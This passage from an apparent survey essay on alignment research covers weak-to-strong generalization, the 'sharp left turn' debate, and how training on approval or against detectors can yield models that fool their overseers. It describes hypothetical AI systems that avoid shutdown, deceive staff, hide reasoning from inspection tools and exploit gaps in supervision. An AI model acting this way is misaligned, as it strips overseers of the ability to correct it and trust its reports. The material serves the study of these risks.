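A second experiment used science questions and a much simpler student, a linear classifier trained on a language model's internal features. The supervisor was a similar classifier given only some of those features, so the student could reproduce it exactly. The student barely improved on its supervisor. Then the researchers replaced the supervisor's labels with correct ones and flipped enough of them at random to match the supervisor's accuracy. This time the student was much more accurate than its labels, because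 random mistakes have no pattern to learn. The two sets of labels were equally accurate, so the difference came entirely from which mistakes they contained.

This is strong evidence that weak-to-strong generalization depends on mistakes being hard to copy, but it doesn't show how easy human mistakes will be to copy. A student that finds the supervisor's answer in the question has a much simpler job than one that has to work out what a person would think. Some human mistakes probably come from carelessness and others from beliefs that many people share. Mistakes that come from shared beliefs are more predictable, and they are the ones a second human checker would miss.

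A 2025 essay also called *Weak-To-Strong Generalization* compares the student to someone learning from a textbook full of typos. If she considers only grammatical sentences, she cannot learn the typos, so she learns roughly what a corrected book would have taught her. A strong enough student could learn the typos too. According to the essay, this would probably take a large gap in ability, just as software that faithfully imitates an old video game console needs a considerably more powerful computer than the console. Burns and colleagues found that plain fine-tuning worked across the gaps they tried, which fits this account, but their larger students copied *fewer* mistakes than their smaller ones. If the essay is right, that trend reverses at some point, and nobody has established where.

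The point may also move as training data change, because pretraining on a lot of output from weaker models trains a student to imitate them.

Ordinary training treats each weak label as a fact, so enough labels will force the student to imitate their source. The essay proposes treating each label as limited evidence instead. If a claim starts with odds of 2 to 1 in its favour, a supporting label might double them to 4 to 1, which raises its probability from 2/3 to 4/5. If every label doubled the odds, enough labels would still push the student towards certainty, so the influence of successive labels must shrink. If the first multiplies the odds by 2, the next by 2^(1/2), the next by 2^(1/4), and so on, together they can never multiply the odds by more than 4. The student then learns what it can from a weak supervisor and keeps its own judgment about the rest. The essay says that the formal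 details are unfinished and that the idea offers no new hope of superhuman performance.

### What the student has already read

Pretraining leakage could inflate the results in another way. GPT-4 had almost certainly read simple science questions like those on one of the benchmarks, along with people's answers to them. The weak labels then only have to draw out a skill that people had already demonstrated in its training text. A model might learn superhuman skills through trial and error, without any text that demonstrates them, and Burns and colleagues expect such skills to be harder to draw out.

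"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" reports measurements that give this worry some support. On seven of the language benchmarks, the paper compares fine-tuning with showing the model five worked examples, using correct labels in both cases. Small models did badly with five examples, but for the largest models, five examples were often about as good as fine-tuning. If five examples are enough to bring out the skill, the knowledge was already easy to elicit, and a high PGR on those tasks is less impressive.

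"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" also includes an image test without this kind of leakage. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and the students used models that had learned from pictures without category labels. The students still recovered roughly half of the gap, so leakage cannot be the whole explanation for weak-to-strong generalization. But people can easily tell dogs from boats, and the visual differences are plain in the pictures themselves. The experiment shows that a latent skill can be easy to draw out, but leaves open whether that holds for a skill that people lack.

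Anthropic later chose test data that a model could not solve just by remembering its pretraining text. It also balanced true and false labels at each level of difficulty in the coding questions, so that a model could not infer the label from the difficulty. Most standard methods then reached a PGR of only about 0.2. AI agents working on the problem still found ways to solve the mathematics and coding tasks without using the weak labels or the student's hidden abilities.

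Weak supervision may also have a performance ceiling. If it works by pointing the student to the closest thing in its training text, then according to the 2025 essay it should reach about the best performance found there, which in many fields is that of the best humans. Anything beyond that would have to come from how the network itself tends to generalize. The essay does not rule this out, since language models do answer questions that nobody has asked before. But the network's tendencies are not human ones, so people would have less reason to expect the results to match what they intended.

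### Drawing out a skill or aligning a model

Readers may reasonably ask how solving chess puzzles relates to alignment. Burns and colleagues answer that the same procedure could draw out knowledge that bears directly on safety, such as whether a program contains a backdoor or whether a statement is true. Developers could then use the resulting model to train other models, or consult it as an oracle.

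Whether that counts as alignment depends partly on the definition. Cotra takes alignment to mean that a model is trying to do what people want, so getting GPT-3 to give its best medical advice is alignment work. Hubinger feared that such work would drift into product engineering. He compared it to research on Go, where people learn a lot about AI if they solve the game with general methods but very little if they rely on tricks specific to Go. He preferred that people work on getting GPT-3 to answer truthfully. Cotra thought this would draw people toward lies that anyone could spot and away from questions where the model knows more than its supervisors. Hubinger said he had not considered that and found Cotra's position more convincing as a result.

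PGR would be the same for a model that is trying to help and for one that performs well only because it expects a grade. Burns and colleagues avoid this difficulty by assuming that the pretrained model has no long-term goals. Their experiments do a good job of testing whether weak supervision can draw out what the model knows, which is most of the problem if the assumption holds. If it doesn't, the experiments measure only how a cooperative model responds to poor instruction.

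Experiments on subjects closer to safety still test a model's skills rather than its goals. *A Pilot Study of Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Safety, Toxicity, and Legal Reasoning* argues that earlier experiments differ in important ways from the real aim of alignment, and applies the method to the three areas in its title. These areas are better choices than chess because they involve judgments that a developer would want from an overseer. But a model with bad goals could also be good at recognizing toxic text.

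The 2025 essay takes a middle position. Nobody has accurate labels for human values, so a method for learning from flawed labels is clearly relevant to alignment, but progress on weak-to-strong training would not necessarily solve alignment. The essay also reports that one of the original researchers had not been working on the method, because it sometimes fails.

In the original plan, Burns and colleagues also assume that people can align a superhuman AI researcher well enough to avoid catastrophe without first settling hard philosophical questions about human values, or about how to combine the values of different people. An obvious objection is that the AI researcher would then face those questions itself, because it would have to align systems far more capable than it is and at some point decide what they should aim for. No experiment so far tests whether weak supervisors can get good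 answers to such questions, and it is hard to see how one could, since there are no experts whose answers everyone would accept as correct.

A possible reply is to use the superhuman researcher only for uncontroversial purposes, such as life-extending medicine. That would avoid the worst of the problem, but it would also give up a central part of the plan, in which the researcher goes on to align much more capable systems.

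### Which differences could better experiments remove?

The narrowness of the tasks is the easiest problem to fix. The only obstacle to testing weak supervision on long programs or reports is the cost of grading them. Burns and colleagues also suggest training a model against a reward model that was itself trained with weak supervision, to see whether the reward model's scores remain sensible when another model is trained to maximize them. That would add some of the optimization that Yudkowsky found missing.

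Better experiments could also make the supervisor's mistakes more realistic. Burns and colleagues propose having children of about eight or nine supervise the strongest current models, to see whether the results resemble those from small-model supervisors. Models are trained on a great deal of text about how people think and make mistakes, so this would come closer to the case where a student can predict its supervisor. Leakage is harder to remove from language models, because people have written about almost any subject that researchers can grade. Researchers could keep a subject out of the pretraining text, but only by training a large model from scratch, and some related material would probably remain.

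Cotra had some ideas for testing oversight beyond the level of the best human experts. Her main example was picking stocks. One model would learn from the judgments of professional analysts using the best available tools, and another from actual prices over the following year. If the first matched the second, the analysts' supervision would have drawn out everything that hindsight could. The later prices give experimenters ground truth that no one had when the analysts made their judgments. This method works only where events eventually show who was right, and Cotra warned that a sufficiently capable AI could tamper with the instruments that record those events.

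For questions without any such outcome, an experiment cannot remove the difference, because scoring requires correct answers. Researchers can hide the answers from the overseer, and from themselves until the method is final, but they still learn only how well the method works on questions that somebody could answer. Applying it to questions that nobody can answer remains an extrapolation, however good the experiment.

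Experiments are similarly limited in how well they can simulate irreversible failure. A team can commit to a single attempt, and holding back GPT-4 until the end was a partial version of this. Such a test can show whether a method works the first time on a somewhat larger model of a familiar kind, but it can't reproduce a first encounter with a system unlike any before it.

The remaining case is a model that plans around its checkers. Researchers can instruct or train a model to deceive its overseer, which removes the assumption that it is cooperative. But they then know that it is deceptive, and they chose how capable it would be. A method that catches this model may not also catch one that learned to deceive without anyone intending it. That depends on how similar the two models are, which a test score can't measure.

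Burns and colleagues write that aligning superhuman models will take not just good scores but an understanding of when and why a method works, which is close to what the theorists at MIRI ask for. Burns and colleagues' plan also relies on the remaining extrapolation being fairly short. It assumes that somewhat superhuman models will be around long enough to help finish the alignment work, and that weak supervision might have to bridge a gap of, say, no more than a factor of 10,000 in effective compute. Their experiments already covered a wider gap, but only between models whose answers people could check.

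## Will alignment hold when capability grows quickly?

Extrapolating slightly beyond tested models is reasonable if nothing changes abruptly. Soares expects an abrupt change, which he described in 2022 as a "sharp left turn". He thinks some AI system will eventually master subjects such as physics, bioengineering and psychology without specific training for its most skilled feats, and will then lose the good behaviour its developers had trained into it. If he is right, even excellent results on present models are weak evidence about the systems that matter most.

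### The argument

The argument has five steps:

1. Very different training tasks reward the same general abilities, such as forming accurate beliefs and choosing actions that work. Soares compares this to arithmetic, where a few simple laws cover everything people count.
2. The world corrects a system that lacks these abilities. False beliefs lead to wrong predictions, bad plans fail, and training removes the fault. But a wrong goal that leads to the right behaviour in every training case causes no error, so nothing removes it.
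3. Capability is therefore an attractor. Systems that start out differently will end up with much the same general abilities if training pushes them far enough. What a system uses those abilities for is a free parameter, and no comparable force pulls it towards what the developers want.
4. At some point, a system gets far enough into this attractor to perform well in domains remote from its training.
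5. Its earlier training in accepting shutdown, for example, now gets in the way of its goals, because a system that is switched off achieves very little. Unless the developers have solved this problem, the trained habit gives way.

Yudkowsky puts the second step most clearly in *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons to expect catastrophe. When a system has a wrong belief, he writes, reality "hits back", and training corrects the belief along with whatever produced it. Nothing similar corrects a goal that fits the training cases but differs from the intended goal elsewhere. Suppose a company trains an assistant to book travel. "Book what the customer wants" and "book what the customer will approve" lead to the same ticket in nearly every training case, so customers' ratings can't show which goal the assistant has learned. Errors in its knowledge of timetables do show up, because a wrong departure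 time makes someone miss a train.

Soares illustrates the later steps with an imaginary company, OpenMind, that trains AI systems in many video games and simulations to pursue objectives its staff describe in English. It also trains them to let certain characters remove them from a game, to avoid strip-mining the landscape in Minecraft, and to answer moral questions correctly. The training works, and the staff conclude that alignment was easy. Then one system takes the left turn. OpenMind had trained it not to convince itself that bad situations were unlikely, and this lesson carries over to new domains because it keeps the system's beliefs accurate, but the training to accept removal does not. The system starts to avoid shutdown and to deceive the staff when that is useful.

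Soares considers an AI redesigning itself one possible route to rapid capability growth, but not a necessary one, and points out that humans outperform other animals without being able to redesign their brains. *Sharp Left Turn*, a later review of his post, argues that many researchers misread him as observing that skills have so far generalized better than alignment, when he claims that specific processes break alignment as skills spread. Evidence that both skills and alignment generalize well in present models would refute the observation but not necessarily the claim.

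### What the evolution analogy is for

The argument relies on MIRI's evolution example, in which natural selection favoured reproduction but produced a taste for sugar and fat. Apes couldn't reason about their reproductive success. When their human descendants became able to, they kept eating and having sex for other reasons, and they invented condoms. People also show little interest in changing these motives. Soares remarks that clever people are often eager to make their beliefs more accurate, but not to replace their enjoyment of a good meal with calculations about reproduction.

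Soares uses the analogy with natural selection to support two claims. First, optimizing a creature very hard for a single result need not make it want that result, even once it can understand it. Second, capability can rise abruptly. Natural selection worked continuously, yet humans with machines quickly surpassed every other animal in flying speed, altitude and the weight they can carry. A single case can show that something is possible, but not that it is likely under different conditions. Soares accepts that human developers, who can foresee the problem and adjust their training, have a better chance than natural selection did.

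The analogy also explains why he isn't reassured when language models answer moral questions well. Chimpanzees learn from human cues more easily than squirrels do. But he sees no reason why chimpanzees would be more likely than squirrels to give up hunger and eat purely to reproduce if someone enhanced both species until they understood evolution. He expects AI systems to keep improving on measures of alignment before the left turn, and thinks this will create a false sense of security.

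### What would follow for oversight

Developers train neural networks by *gradient descent*, which repeatedly makes small changes to a network's parameters to reduce its error. An overseer's judgments affect the model through these changes. In an imaginary dialogue in his survey of research plans, Soares has the researcher Vivek Hebbar suppose that people can judge well whether an action has good consequences. Every correction would then make the system a little more capable and a little closer to what people want, and enough training should make it both highly capable and aligned.

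Soares replies that this assumes all of the system's gains come from training. Much of what humans can do comes from culture and textbooks rather than from natural selection. An AI might similarly build up knowledge and methods while it works. If it kept these in notes, for example, or taught them to other copies of itself, a developer who could correct the model only through gradient descent might have no easy way to change them. Even a perfect overseer would be grading only part of the process that made the system capable.

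Another dialogue concerns *eliciting latent knowledge*, a proposal to train a second system, the reporter, alongside the main model. The reporter would reveal what the model knows, including whether it was considering deception, so that developers could train the bad behaviour out. An imaginary version of Ryan Greenblatt, who had worked on the idea, argues that if gradient descent can create an intelligent system, a similar procedure should be able to decode it.

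Soares objects that the reporter could fail when developers need it. He imagines scientists scanning the brains of mammals throughout their evolution. They learn to read the visual system quite well, and they plan to correct the animals' hunger once the animals can understand reproductive success. Then one species invents language and abstract mathematics, and their tools for reading the visual system are of little use for reading thoughts about topology. A reporter trained on an AI's old concepts could similarly fail to interpret the new ones the AI acquires. If the reporter can interpret them, it must be very capable itself, and the developers then have to keep it honest through its own left turn.

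Soares applies the same reasoning to other plans. A truthful AI could tell its developers whether it was plotting against them, but they would need a reason to expect truthfulness to survive better than other trained properties. He thinks even an AI that reliably made as much diamond as possible after the turn would be an enormous advance, and diamond is far easier to define than truth. Interpretability would solve the problem on its own only if the tools worked on difficult concepts in the transformed system, the system's design let people aim it at a concept of their choice, and the tools gave people enough understanding to do so. He doubts that any of these conditions would hold.

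A measurement taken before the turn would therefore reveal little about behaviour after it. A high PGR shows that weak labels drew out skills the student already had, but not how the student would behave if it later acquired concepts that neither the supervisor nor the experimenters had. Sandwiching results have the same limit, since the experts can check only the kinds of work they understand.

Soares acknowledges that people who doubt his position now will probably keep doubting it until it is too late, because he thinks most of the advance warning is already available. He says a better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind. He might also update if AI passed certain levels of capability without a left turn, but he doesn't specify those levels.

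### Splitting the claim into parts

Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, made the argument easier to assess by separating three claims:

- Capabilities will generalize to many domains without training specific to each. In stronger versions of this claim, they do so all at the same time, or in a sudden jump.
- Alignment techniques that worked before will fail during this transition.
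- People will not be able to intervene, either because they don't notice in time or because they notice and cannot find a solution in time.

They also proposed ways a jump might happen. A model with permanent memory could accumulate knowledge until it passed some critical point. A model could come across an explanation of how to reason step by step in a new field, so that the same computation produced a week's worth of thinking instead of a day's. Or it could realize that it is an AI in training, which would let it use its existing abilities in more effective plans. In each case, the jump comes when a model whose skills had been improving smoothly gains one missing ingredient.

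Steady progress is evidence against the claim that capabilities will jump suddenly, but not against the claim that alignment techniques will fail on more capable systems. Krakovna later judged that the danger doesn't require the strongest versions of these claims. It would be enough if capabilities generalized far, alignment techniques failed in some less fundamental way (for instance, interpretability tools might miss deceptive reasoning), and people didn't respond well enough.

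Krakovna and colleagues also sketched a plan for getting through a left turn. Before the turn, developers would look for a model that has good goals and can reason about them, and would then rely on the model to preserve those goals. With such a model, it might not matter if the reporter or the interpretability tools stopped working during the transition. The good goals need to come before the model understands its situation, because a model that understands its situation while it still has bad goals has a reason to hide them. Developers who detect bad goals should therefore start again.

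The plan could fail if models with good goals are much rarer than models that only appear to have them, or if the ability to reflect on goals arrives together with all the other abilities, which would be too late. One reader raised a more basic objection: a model could preserve its goals perfectly and still turn out badly. If its goals were never quite what people wanted, greater ability would bring out the difference, just as better technology did with human desires and reproductive success. Krakovna agreed that this was a significant challenge. She expected that a model that really aimed to help people would ask them for guidance when its concepts changed, but that again assumes the model already has nearly the right goal.

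### Was evolution anything like training?

The alignment researcher Quintin Pope makes the most detailed argument against the analogy in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). He argues that human capability grew quickly because humans escaped an unusual bottleneck. An animal learns throughout its life, but nearly everything it has learned is lost when it dies, and only its genes pass to the next generation. Humans began to use culture to pass on what they had learned, which preserved an enormous amount of learning that would otherwise have been lost.

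Pope estimates that culture accumulates information about 100,000 times faster than genes do, even if only a ten-thousandth of what people learn enters the culture. If a brain makes two updates per second and a generation lasts 20 years, one person's brain makes about 2 × 60 × 60 × 24 × 365 × 20 ≈ 1.26 billion updates in the time natural selection takes to make one. This speedup did not require the brain itself to improve suddenly.

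An AI developer who copied evolution would run vast numbers of learning processes, delete each one when it finished, and keep only a slight adjustment to the starting conditions of the next. Companies instead put most of their computing power into training one large model. For GPT-4, OpenAI could predict some aspects of performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computation, so little untapped capability was left to be released suddenly. Pope compares the evolution analogy to a warning from a car maker whose vehicles sometimes explode because it fitted landmines as hubcaps. The warning doesn't apply to other car makers, because they don't build cars that way.

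He also rejects the lesson about goals. In the usual telling, evolution trained humans in one environment, and they then misbehaved in another. But people keep learning throughout their lives, so a person who grows up with ice cream has a new brain with the same design as an ancient human's but different training. Her case therefore shows that different training produces different desires, not that a finished system pursues the wrong goal when it leaves its training environment.

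Critics of Pope replied that evolution had found ways around the genetic bottleneck many times before humans. He answered that those channels can carry only a fixed amount of information, so they give each generation a constant advantage, while human culture can keep growing and so changes the rate of progress. A reader of the original essay pointed to a second acceleration, after the invention of agriculture, which the start of cultural transmission does not obviously explain. Pope may well have explained the first human takeoff without having shown that general intelligence produces only one.

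He does not rule out rapid progress in AI, which could come from AI systems that do AI research or that seek out new training data for themselves. He expects both to be less abrupt than the rise of human culture and to leave room for experiments. To argue that alignment would survive such progress, he lists eight alignment techniques, including training on human feedback, and eleven recent advances in capability, including better rules for scaling up models and ways of training with less memory. He doesn't expect any of the advances to seriously disrupt any of the techniques, though a new design might require some retuning. He makes an exception for techniques that depend on a model's internal structure, such as interpretability. He also considers self-selected training data riskier because models get many of their values from data.

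This is a prediction, and Pope urges others to test it by picking a pair at random and measuring the interference. It also covers changes that people made to models they then retrained and inspected. Soares would expect these pairs to work too, because a more efficient numerical format does not give a model new concepts or a reason to resist its training. Pope argues persuasively that the human case should not shape expectations for AI. But evolution does not appear in the first three steps of the argument, and without it those steps are abstract and no known case supports them.

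### Gradual change and concrete problems

Christiano, who had been developing the proposal to elicit latent knowledge at the Alignment Research Center, replied to Soares's survey in 2022. He thought Soares had misdescribed the task as decoding a finished alien mind from outside. Gradient descent changes a model a little at a time, he argued, so a developer who has an accurate reporter before one step only needs to find an accurate reporter after it. If this succeeds at every step, the reporter never has to adapt to a large change all at once.

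Repeating a small step many times can still go wrong. If, hypothetically, each step had a 99.99% chance of preserving accuracy, the chance that all of 10,000 steps would succeed is only 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Developers would have to detect and repair errors along the way. Christiano argues that the problem of the left turn then becomes the problem of keeping the reporter accurate through ordinary training, which he was already working on.

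He had also considered capabilities that don't come from gradient descent. A model might search for solutions internally, select among competing ideas, work out better ways to think, or create other agents to help it. Some of these possibilities raise real problems, but he didn't think any of them defeated the approach. If alignment has succeeded so far, the model will want to stay aligned when it tries a new way of thinking. It might fail, just as people who want a good future might build AI that ruins it, but it would be working on the problem with its developers.

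His method was to write down specific ways a capability could work far outside training, then check whether an alignment technique would keep working alongside it. For example, a model might have an accurate picture of cause and effect, reason through longer chains of valid deductions, or continue learning by trial and error after deployment. If the technique would fail where the capability still worked, he added that failure to a list of problems to solve. He asked Soares for a case of this kind that would break the approach. He thought phrases like "capabilities well" were too vague to guide research, and he suspected that the vagueness hid serious holes in the argument.

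Wentworth answered that stating the problem concretely might be the hard part. If so, a researcher who works only on failures he can already describe would keep missing the one that matters. Christiano replied that existing plans fail in more basic, describable ways, and that nobody had yet found a set of otherwise promising plans that all fail because of a left turn. He compared his critics to someone who tells a cryptographer not to bother with attackers who secretly relay messages between two people, because the real difficulty is that security is hard.

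Christiano has the stronger argument about how to do research, since researchers can't tell what to try on a problem that nobody can describe. But the lack of a description isn't evidence that the problem is absent. His list contained the mechanisms that he and his colleagues had thought of by 2022, and Soares and Wentworth doubt that it is complete.

### Which generalizes further?

Some researchers disagree with Soares about whether capability generalizes further than alignment. Beren Millidge argues that alignment will probably generalize further, because judging an outcome is usually easier than bringing it about. For example, most people don't know how to make a devastating plague but are sure they don't want one, and young children know what they want long before they can get it. Millidge also argues that a cautious system can treat any outcome it is unsure about as bad, whereas uncertainty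 about how to do something usually leads to failure. Human writing is also full of discussion about values, so a language model learns about them without special effort.

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who reviewed the debate in 2025, thinks the two sides make different assumptions. If an AI is firmly motivated to do what people want, its understanding of their wishes can guide it through many new situations, as Millidge says. Soares doubts that the motivation would survive the changes that greater capability brings. Evidence that a model understands human values doesn't settle the disagreement, because it doesn't show that the model is motivated to act on them.

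Byrnes accepts much of Pope's criticism of the evolution analogy but thinks Pope's account of culture overlooks that, to make progress, a person or an AI must pick out the good ideas and keep building on them, not just pass ideas on. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, with no new data, because they can tell whether an idea makes sense. An AI system can practise chess or formal proofs alone because a program checks its results, but no such program exists for philosophy, military strategy or running a business.

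An AI with this kind of judgment in every field could improve indefinitely, and would keep discovering options its training had never covered. Its beliefs would stay accurate because it could test them against the world and each other, but Byrnes sees no equivalent test that would keep its goals in line with human ones. In early 2025, he thought released models had hardly any of this ability. Several generations of models have appeared since, and AI agents now run alignment experiments, so his assessment may no longer hold.

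Byrnes replaces evolution with a story about Ev, a designer who created humans 100,000 years ago. Ev wanted them to reproduce successfully, gave them drives that worked well in Africa at the time, and then left. One drive made them enjoy views from high ground, which helped them find food and spot danger. When she returns today, some humans satisfy that drive by exploring imaginary landscapes in video games, and others take drugs to suppress the hunger she designed. Ev would certainly be surprised, but whether she would be unhappy depends on exactly what she wanted. Byrnes notes that other writers consider humanity's survival and spread a fair success for natural selection. The story supports a weaker conclusion than Soares's, namely that developers should expect goals to develop in directions they did not foresee.

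Human developers could supervise their AI much more closely than Ev did. Byrnes considers this the most important difference, but he doubts that people will be able to follow every step once AI systems work much faster without them. He also asks what would make an AI use its inventiveness on its assigned problem rather than on finding new ways to satisfy its own drives. He doesn't think success or failure is the default on that question, but he is mostly pessimistic.

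In the discussion that followed, Joel Burget argued that progress will be gradual enough for developers to fix problems between one model and the next. He cited an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that the computation needed for pretraining grows as the 20th power of the desired accuracy. On that estimate, raising accuracy by a factor of 1.1 takes nearly seven times as much computation (1.1²⁰). Byrnes replied that the computation needed to build a better model is separate from what a given model can learn afterwards. Humans have roughly the same brains as 100,000 years ago, yet they have gone from stone tools to nuclear weapons. He added that the change could still take a couple of years, though he expected people to waste that time.

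### Evidence from recent models

By January 2026, many more measurements were available. Leike, by then at Anthropic, argued that models were becoming better aligned, based partly on automated audits in which AI systems look for bad behaviour in other models. A reader asked whether developers might be removing only the obvious signs of misalignment while subtler kinds developed unseen.

Leike agreed that audits alone would not be convincing, and he also relied on fixed sets of test questions, interpretability tools, investigations by researchers, and the experience of millions of daily users. He argued that a newly pretrained model is neither aligned nor misaligned, so the useful question is how misalignment could arise. Researchers who deliberately create misaligned models have had to work hard to produce them, and could then remove the misalignment with more training on human feedback.

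This is good evidence against the idea that present models slide into serious misalignment on their own. It answers the question about symptoms less well, because researchers also rely on tests to judge whether the misalignment is gone, and a model that recognizes a test may behave better in it. Leike thinks that training on human feedback selects one character from the many that a pretrained model has absorbed, but he conceded that this character is not fully consistent and can slip in very long conversations. So even a change as mild as a longer conversation can weaken trained behaviour, although users and researchers can see this happen and developers can work on it.

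In the left turn Soares describes, a system's new abilities put it beyond its developers' control. Leike's evidence comes from models that developers can still test and retrain. If one of these models failed a serious safety test, its developers could recognize the problem and hold the model back, so the failure would not be a left turn.

Better scores on alignment measures also do little to show whether Soares or Leike is right. Soares predicted in 2022 that these scores would improve before the turn, so improvement is about as likely on his view as on Leike's.

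Soares has no evidence from the disputed range of capability either. Models have become far more capable since 2022 without an evident left turn. That should count somewhat against an early one, but it is hard to say how much because he named no threshold. Leike thinks that automating alignment research at a human level requires little generalization beyond human ability, but he says it is not yet clear how to go much further. He would leave that problem to the automated researchers, who would have to align their own successors.

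Experiments could get somewhat closer to the disputed range of capability by using models that keep learning after training and measuring their alignment before and after they acquire a new skill. Pope recommended studying current systems of this kind. But Soares's prediction is about systems that their operators cannot contain, and experimenting on those would be unsafe.

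## Could a model learn to fool its overseer without being noticed?

Ordinary training might teach a model to fool its overseer, even without a sudden jump in ability, because training rewards approval. The overseer approves good answers, but also bad answers it can't tell from good ones. If reviewers approve any program that passes their tests and looks sensible, a program with a flaw they can't detect gets the same reward as one that works.

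### What approval selects for

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them bad, and the overseer rejects 95% of the bad answers and accepts all the other answers. Of the 905 answers it accepts, 5 are bad, or about 0.55%. Now suppose training changes which bad answers the model gives, until all 100 are of a kind the overseer never catches. The overseer then accepts all 1,000 answers, and 10% of them are bad, about 18 times the earlier share. If the developers test the overseer again on their original collection of bad answers, it will still catch 95% of them, because neither the overseer nor the collection has changed.

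Approval alone doesn't cause this shift; something has to favour the undetectable errors over good answers. If both earn exactly the same reward, training removes the recognizable errors and leaves the ratio of good answers to undetectable errors at 900 to 5. The overseer may prefer undetectable errors to good answers, or they may be easier to produce, since a model that can't solve a problem may still be able to write a convincing wrong solution.

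Even a slight preference for undetectable errors can be enough to make them common. Suppose an overseer wrongly rejects one good answer in ten, perhaps because the truth is sometimes unwelcome, but always approves the errors it can't detect. If each round of training keeps answers in proportion to their approval, the ratio of these errors to good answers grows by a factor of 1/0.9 per round. If there are 5 errors for every 900 good answers at the start, errors make up more than 10% of all answers after 29 rounds. Real training is messier, but it also involves far more than 29 steps.

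Developers can look for the shift by sampling fresh answers instead of reusing the old test set. If 10% of accepted answers are bad, a random sample of 100 of them will contain about ten bad ones, and the chance that it contains none is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003%. But somebody has to recognize the new errors, and without outside experts, developers may have to rely on the overseer the model has already learned to satisfy.

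### Pressure from training and pressure from the model

Gradient descent can push a model towards answers that exploit an overseer's mistakes, but it doesn't plan. In his 2021 comments on Cotra's draft, Hubinger wrote that such training processes are dumb enough that a good overseer could mostly avoid being tricked by them. He did not expect the overseer to do as well against a model that was trying to deceive it.

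A training process finds an overseer's weak points by trying many answers, some of which the overseer rejects. A capable model that understood its overseer could search for those weak points privately and leave no failed attempts to learn from. Tax inspectors face a similar difference. Some taxpayers repeat whatever deductions got through last year and drop the ones that didn't. They may end up exploiting a gap in the rules, but an inspector can study their rejected claims and close the gap. An accountant who has read the inspectors' manual can work out in advance which false claims will pass and submit only those.

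Hubinger concluded that once a model is actively trying to trick the tools people use to inspect it, it is too late for those tools to help. He still valued them because developers could use them during training to see how a model was developing and avoid producing a deceptive one.

Yudkowsky also thought that having some idea of what a system was thinking would help, at least by providing a few warnings. He expected these to keep working for longer than checks on outward behaviour, because a system needs more ability to hide its thoughts from an inspection tool, including the intention to hide them, than to manipulate people through words and actions. He feared that companies in a race would see the warnings and continue anyway.

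Developers who can detect a model's bad thoughts will be tempted to train them away. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that training against such a detector selects partly for better thoughts and partly for bad thoughts that the detector misses. This is the same effect as in the worked example, with a detector instead of an overseer. Cotra had a similar worry in 2021 and wanted to keep inspection tools out of training so that their readings would remain informative.

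Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher in the discussion, saw more promise in using the tools. An overseer who can see how a model reasons can reward it for reaching the right answer for the right reason, and he hoped this would select heavily against treachery. Hubinger agreed that developers should ideally put no pressure on the tools, but he considered the risk very manageable because the pressure would come from the training process, not from a deceptive model.

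Cotra's rule still lets developers act on what a detector finds. They can discard a bad model and start again, as Krakovna and colleagues recommend. Suppose half of all training runs produce a model with bad goals, and a detector that plays no part in training passes every good model but misses one bad model in ten. Out of 100 runs, 50 good models and 5 bad ones pass, so a model that passes has a 5 in 55, or about 9%, chance of being bad. Starting over more times doesn't change this figure if the runs are independent. Training against the detector can raise it, because each change to the model can also teach the model to avoid detection.

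Starting over is expensive, though, and it works badly if good models are rare. If 90 runs in 100 produced models with bad goals, 10 good models and 9 of the 90 bad ones would pass. The runs also stop being independent if the developers keep adjusting their methods until a model passes, because the developers are then optimizing against the detector themselves, only more slowly.

### Errors the supervisor cannot see

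Researchers can study this on a small scale with weak-to-strong experiments. PGR doesn't show whether a student's remaining errors are ones its supervisor would notice. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) tried to measure that in *Super(ficial)-Alignment*. They used pairs of replies to a prompt, with one reply less harmful than the other. The models ranged from GPT-2 to Mistral-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, and a few more tests used Llama models with up to 70 billion.

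The weak supervisor learned from 4,000 pairs with correct labels, then labelled another 4,000 for the student. One copy of the student trained on these labels alone. A second copy was also trained towards a conflicting aim. In one version, it got an extra reward whenever it preferred the harmful reply. In a more realistic version, it trained on 4,000 examples of helpfulness, which can conflict with harmlessness when somebody asks for help with something dangerous.

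The second copy got some pairs wrong that the first had got right. To find out whether the supervisor could have noticed these new errors, Yang and colleagues trained both the weak and the strong model on correct labels. They counted a model as knowing a pair if it then gave the right reply at least 75% confidence. Their measure is

deception score = (new errors on pairs that only the strong model knows) / (all new errors)

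If the conflicting aim caused 200 new errors, 60 of them on such pairs, the score would be 0.3. On reward modelling, every score was around 0.2 or higher, and some were above 0.5, especially with the smallest supervisor. Scores were higher with stronger students and lower with stronger supervisors.

Yang and colleagues treat any score above zero as deception, because a well-supervised student should make its new errors elsewhere first. But chance could also produce a positive score. If 30% of pairs were known only to the student and the new errors were spread evenly over all pairs, the score would be about 0.3. A stronger student knows more pairs, so chance alone would give it a higher score. Yang and colleagues checked for this using the largest GPT-2 model as supervisor. The score grew faster than the share of pairs that only the student knew, so chance doesn't explain the whole trend.

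Another explanation requires no deception. The student may learn less from its supervisor about pairs the supervisor can't judge well, which makes its behaviour there easier to change. One of the paper's examples fits this well. The prompt asks for ways to steal electricity, and one of the two replies suggests legal ways to get cheaper energy. GPT-2, the supervisor, gave that reply 43% confidence, which is close to even. Mistral-7B gave it 99% after training on correct labels, but only 53% after training on GPT-2's labels. Adding the helpfulness data reduced this to 30%. The student had barely favoured the right reply to begin with, so a fairly small push could make it favour the wrong one, even if it had no information about GPT-2's weaknesses.

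Two further tests don't rule this explanation out. In the first, students saw only which reply the supervisor preferred, not how confident it was, and the pattern persisted. Yang and colleagues suggest that strong models can roughly sense what their supervisors know. In the second, the researchers kept only labels that the supervisor had got right with high confidence, but this didn't solve the problem. They suspect that the student can infer its supervisor's weak areas from which examples it receives. But removing the uncertain labels also leaves the student with no instruction on those pairs, so a second aim would still meet little resistance there.

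When the weak supervisor trained an intermediate model, which then trained Mistral-7B, scores were consistently lower, but some errors remained. Yang and colleagues also looked for deception without any conflicting aim and found a similar pattern, but they could not separate it from the effect of the supervisor's own wrong labels. Each result comes from a single run because the experiments were expensive.

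The results matter for oversight even if the students did not intend to deceive. Companies regularly train a model for several purposes at once. If training for a commercial purpose weakens the effect of safety training first in the cases that the safety overseer doesn't understand, the overseer will underestimate the damage.

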